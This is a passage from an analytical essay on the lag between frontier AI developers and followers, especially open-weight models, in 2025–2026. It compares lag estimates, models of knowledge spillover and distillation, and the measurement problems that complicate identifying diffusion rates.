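| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
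| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The trend depends on the source. Epoch AI's lag rose slightly, AISI's fell by about a third, and Raschka's releases show no clear direction. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and test each era's models on benchmarks from that era. They find that in each era, open models took half as long to match the era's first closed model as they had in the era before. That is a strong trend, but three eras give only two comparisons, and the team chose the models and benchmarks partly by subjective judgment.

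### Open models as a stand-in for the follower

The gap between open and closed models is only a proxy for the gap between follower and leader. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5. In Epoch AI's table, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150. This gap is wider than the average gap between open and closed models, even though one company built both. It reflects what OpenAI chose to give away and how much computing power it spent on each model, not how fast knowledge travels between rivals.

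The figures also don't follow one developer over time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, by Epoch AI's estimate, and DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth as much. A change in the lag from one release to the other therefore combines any change in spillover with the effect of switching to a follower that had far less compute. Some followers also keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, so comparisons of open models omit them.

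Lags between the leading companies can be much shorter. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by late October 2026. Fable 5.1 had been public for less than eight weeks at that point. This comparison is closer to the two-company race in the models, but a difference of a few weeks is hard to measure when each company releases a major model only every few months.

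### The acceleration of 2026 as a test

Progress at the frontier sped up in 2026, which might supply the missing change of pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included, and this may be the better one to use here because open models trail the whole frontier, not just Anthropic.

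To see what such a change could reveal, suppose the leader grows at 10 percent a month and the follower is three months behind, as open models were in Epoch AI's first estimate. Half of the follower's growth comes from its own research, except that a pure copier gets no growth from its own research and a follower without spillover gets all of it that way. The leader's pace then doubles, and the table gives the lag one year later.

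| Rule | Only the leader speeds up | Follower's own research doubles too | Spillover doubles as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 1.5 months |
| Gap in levels | 3.5 months | 2.6 months | 1.5 months |
| Gap in logarithms | 4.1 months | 2.8 months | 1.5 months |
| Logistic | 4.8 months | 3.0 months | 1.5 months |
| No spillover | 7.5 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |

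A steady lag would favour a fixed delay, or one of the gap rules combined with faster research by the follower. It would also fit a model with no spillover in which the follower is equal to the leader and speeds up only when it reaches the capability at which the leader sped up. A lag that had risen by a month or two would suggest that the follower's own research had not kept pace with the leader's. If the lag had halved, it would most likely be because AI had sped up copying as much as research. But the lag would also halve without any copying if both developers sped up on the same date.

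The measured general lag was three months in October 2025, four in early 2026, and two or three on Raschka's index at the end of the year. These figures are evidence against a follower that gets no spillover and whose research has not sped up, since its lag should have reached seven and a half months. They are weaker evidence against logistic diffusion to a follower whose own research stood still. The other rules all remain possible, because most of the predictions in the first two columns are within about a month of each other, and the change from Epoch AI's index to Raschka's could alone account for a difference of a month. If the frontier sped up by a factor of only 1.4, the four spillover rules predict lags between 3.0 and 3.9 months even when the follower's research does not speed up.

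In cybersecurity, the lag seems to have shrunk while progress sped up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task AI can complete doubles every eight months, and in February 2026 that it doubles every 4.7 months. If we measure the older lag at the older pace and the newer lag at the newer pace, open models went from 0.8–1.3 doublings behind to 0.9–1.5. On this measure, the gap in capability hardly changed, and the lag in months shrank because progress was faster. That pattern favours a copying delay that shortens as research speeds up.

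However, AISI's newer estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so it partly corrects the old one and doesn't necessarily mean the pace changed. If capability was doubling every 4.7 months all along, open models went from 1.3–2.1 doublings behind to 0.9–1.5. They were then catching up while capability grew at a steady pace, perhaps because their developers had more compute or were distilling more. The conclusion to draw from these lags therefore depends on when the acceleration began.

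AISI's July comparison also came too early to show how open models respond when the leaders accelerate. GLM-5.2 matched models from November 2025 and February 2026, but the largest jumps AISI has seen came in April, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a follower trails by half a year, its response to such jumps can be seen only half a year later. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

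### How large was the acceleration, and did it last?

A one-off jump in the leader's progress affects the gap differently from a lasting change of pace. Suppose the leader gains three months' worth of progress at once and then returns to its old speed. Under the rule in logarithms, with the same numbers as before, the gap doubles immediately, and half of the extra gap closes in about four months. The lag eventually returns to three months. A researcher who mistook the jump for a lasting acceleration might conclude from the shrinking gap that the follower had learned to copy faster.

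In 2026 it was hard to tell a one-time jump from a lasting speedup. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's Anthropic data and found that they fit a jump at the Mythos model followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no other change, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

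The break is much sharper in OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained the benefits of two years of ordinary research at once. If so, part of the break came from OpenAI's own backlog, and a follower without one would have had no reason to speed up in the same way.

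The two kinds of measure also disagree. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while the ECI does not. METR's tentative answer is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. This complicates a test of spillover because Epoch AI measures the lag on the ECI. If the ECI shows no change of pace, a steady lag on it leaves nothing for spillover to explain.

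An earlier acceleration in AI progress could serve as a second test. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. But Raschka's list has only one release from before the change, Llama 3.1 405B, and one from soon after it, DeepSeek-R1, and the two came from different developers with very different amounts of compute.

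### What else could move the lag

Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the public one. If leaders hold each model for one month before release and open developers release theirs at once, a public lag of three months means a true lag of four. If leaders start holding models for three months, the true lag can rise to six months while the public lag stays at three. METR used unreleased models to estimate the acceleration, but all the lags above come from public models, so the pace and the lag describe different sets of systems.

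Comparisons over time also require a consistent capability scale. Epoch AI's scale changed between its October 2025 estimate of the gap between open and closed models, about 7 points, and its 2026 estimate of 8 points. Dividing each gap by its lag gives a frontier moving at 2.3 points a month and then 2.0, but the change of scale means that the difference is not evidence of a slowdown. The gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, for example, was about 6 points in the earlier table and is under 3 in the later one. Calendar lag does not change if a rescaling keeps models in the same order, but this revision reversed the order of o3 and the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could affect lag estimates as well.

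Nobody knows, either, whether a point on such an index is a step in level or in logarithm. Pretraining loss, for example, is the logarithm of perplexity, another common measure, so modellers with the same data would be using logarithms if they fit the gap in loss and levels if they fit the gap in perplexity. At present both rules would give nearly the same diffusion, because the gap is narrow. Over three months at OpenAI's recent pace, loss falls by 0.039 and perplexity by 3.8 percent. The choice between loss and a benchmark index matters more. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

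Developers may also tune their models to benchmarks. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, which would make followers look closer than they are. METR could not rule out a related effect in its estimate. According to Bot Mutiny, one of METR's two explanations for the lower all-developer figure was that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Suppose tuning adds 2 points to a follower's score and the frontier gains 2 points a month. The measured lag is then a month too short. If the frontier's pace doubles, the error falls to half a month, so the measured change in the lag would be wrong even if tuning stayed the same.

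The follower's compute also changes, and its growth can shorten the lag without any spillover. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity installed each quarter doubles every nine months, and that about 10 percent of the world's total since 2022 has gone to China, against 72 percent to the United States. Training compute alone does not explain the recent gains of open models. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 6 points higher than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 in Epoch AI's table, with less than one and a half times the training compute. The rest of the gain could have come from the developers' own ideas, shared research or the leaders' models. Separating these sources would also require knowing how much compute each developer used for experiments, which the table does not give.

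Distillation causes a different problem, because it works only on models that the follower can query. Every lag in the table comes from years in which leaders sold access to most of their best models. A diffusion rate estimated from those years would be too high for a future in which leaders keep their best models in-house. Gan's rate, which is based on forecasters' judgments rather than measured lags, would also need revising whenever leaders changed their release policy.

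### Measurements that would identify the term

The most useful data would be lags in internal capability. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed loss as a measure for comparing developers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied with Anthropic's curve. Both companies would have to test their models on the same text for two such curves to show a lag, and OpenAI used a dataset drawn from its own code. They would also need a second measure for what reinforcement learning adds, since loss doesn't capture it.

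Even perfect capability curves would not be enough to determine the diffusion rate. Suppose a follower gains 1.0 units a month when it is 3 units behind and 1.5 when it is 6 units behind. If its own research stayed the same, the diffusion rate is 0.17 a month per unit of gap. But if the follower automated some of its research, and this accounts for half of the increase, the rate is only 0.08. An investigator would therefore also need data on the follower's research compute, staff and degree of automation. METR saw much of this at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers.

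The time it takes to replicate a named method is easier to observe. For each important method, one would record when the leader first used it, when outsiders could first learn of it, and when a rival had a working version. If replication takes the same number of months when the pace of research doubles, the fixed delay is the right form; if it takes half as many, the delay is better counted in research cycles. Cloutier and colleagues' finding that the time halved from one era to the next is a rough version of this test, but they measured how long rivals took to match a whole model, so their result also reflects differences in compute and data. The list should also include methods that nobody has yet copied, because a list of successes alone would make copying look faster than it is.

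If the leader stops releasing new models but continues its research, the result is a natural experiment on how knowledge reaches the follower. In the earlier worked example, diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress. If all of that diffusion came through public models, then after three months the follower would have slowed by a third but lost only half a month of progress, too little to notice when open models come out months apart. After six months it would have lost nearly two months of progress, which existing indexes might detect. A follower that learned from papers and former employees instead would not slow down.

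Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a poor natural experiment on distillation, because followers could still query GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to customers that same month. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need a skill that every leading developer withheld at about the same time, and a record of whether followers improved more slowly at that skill than at skills they could still learn from public models.
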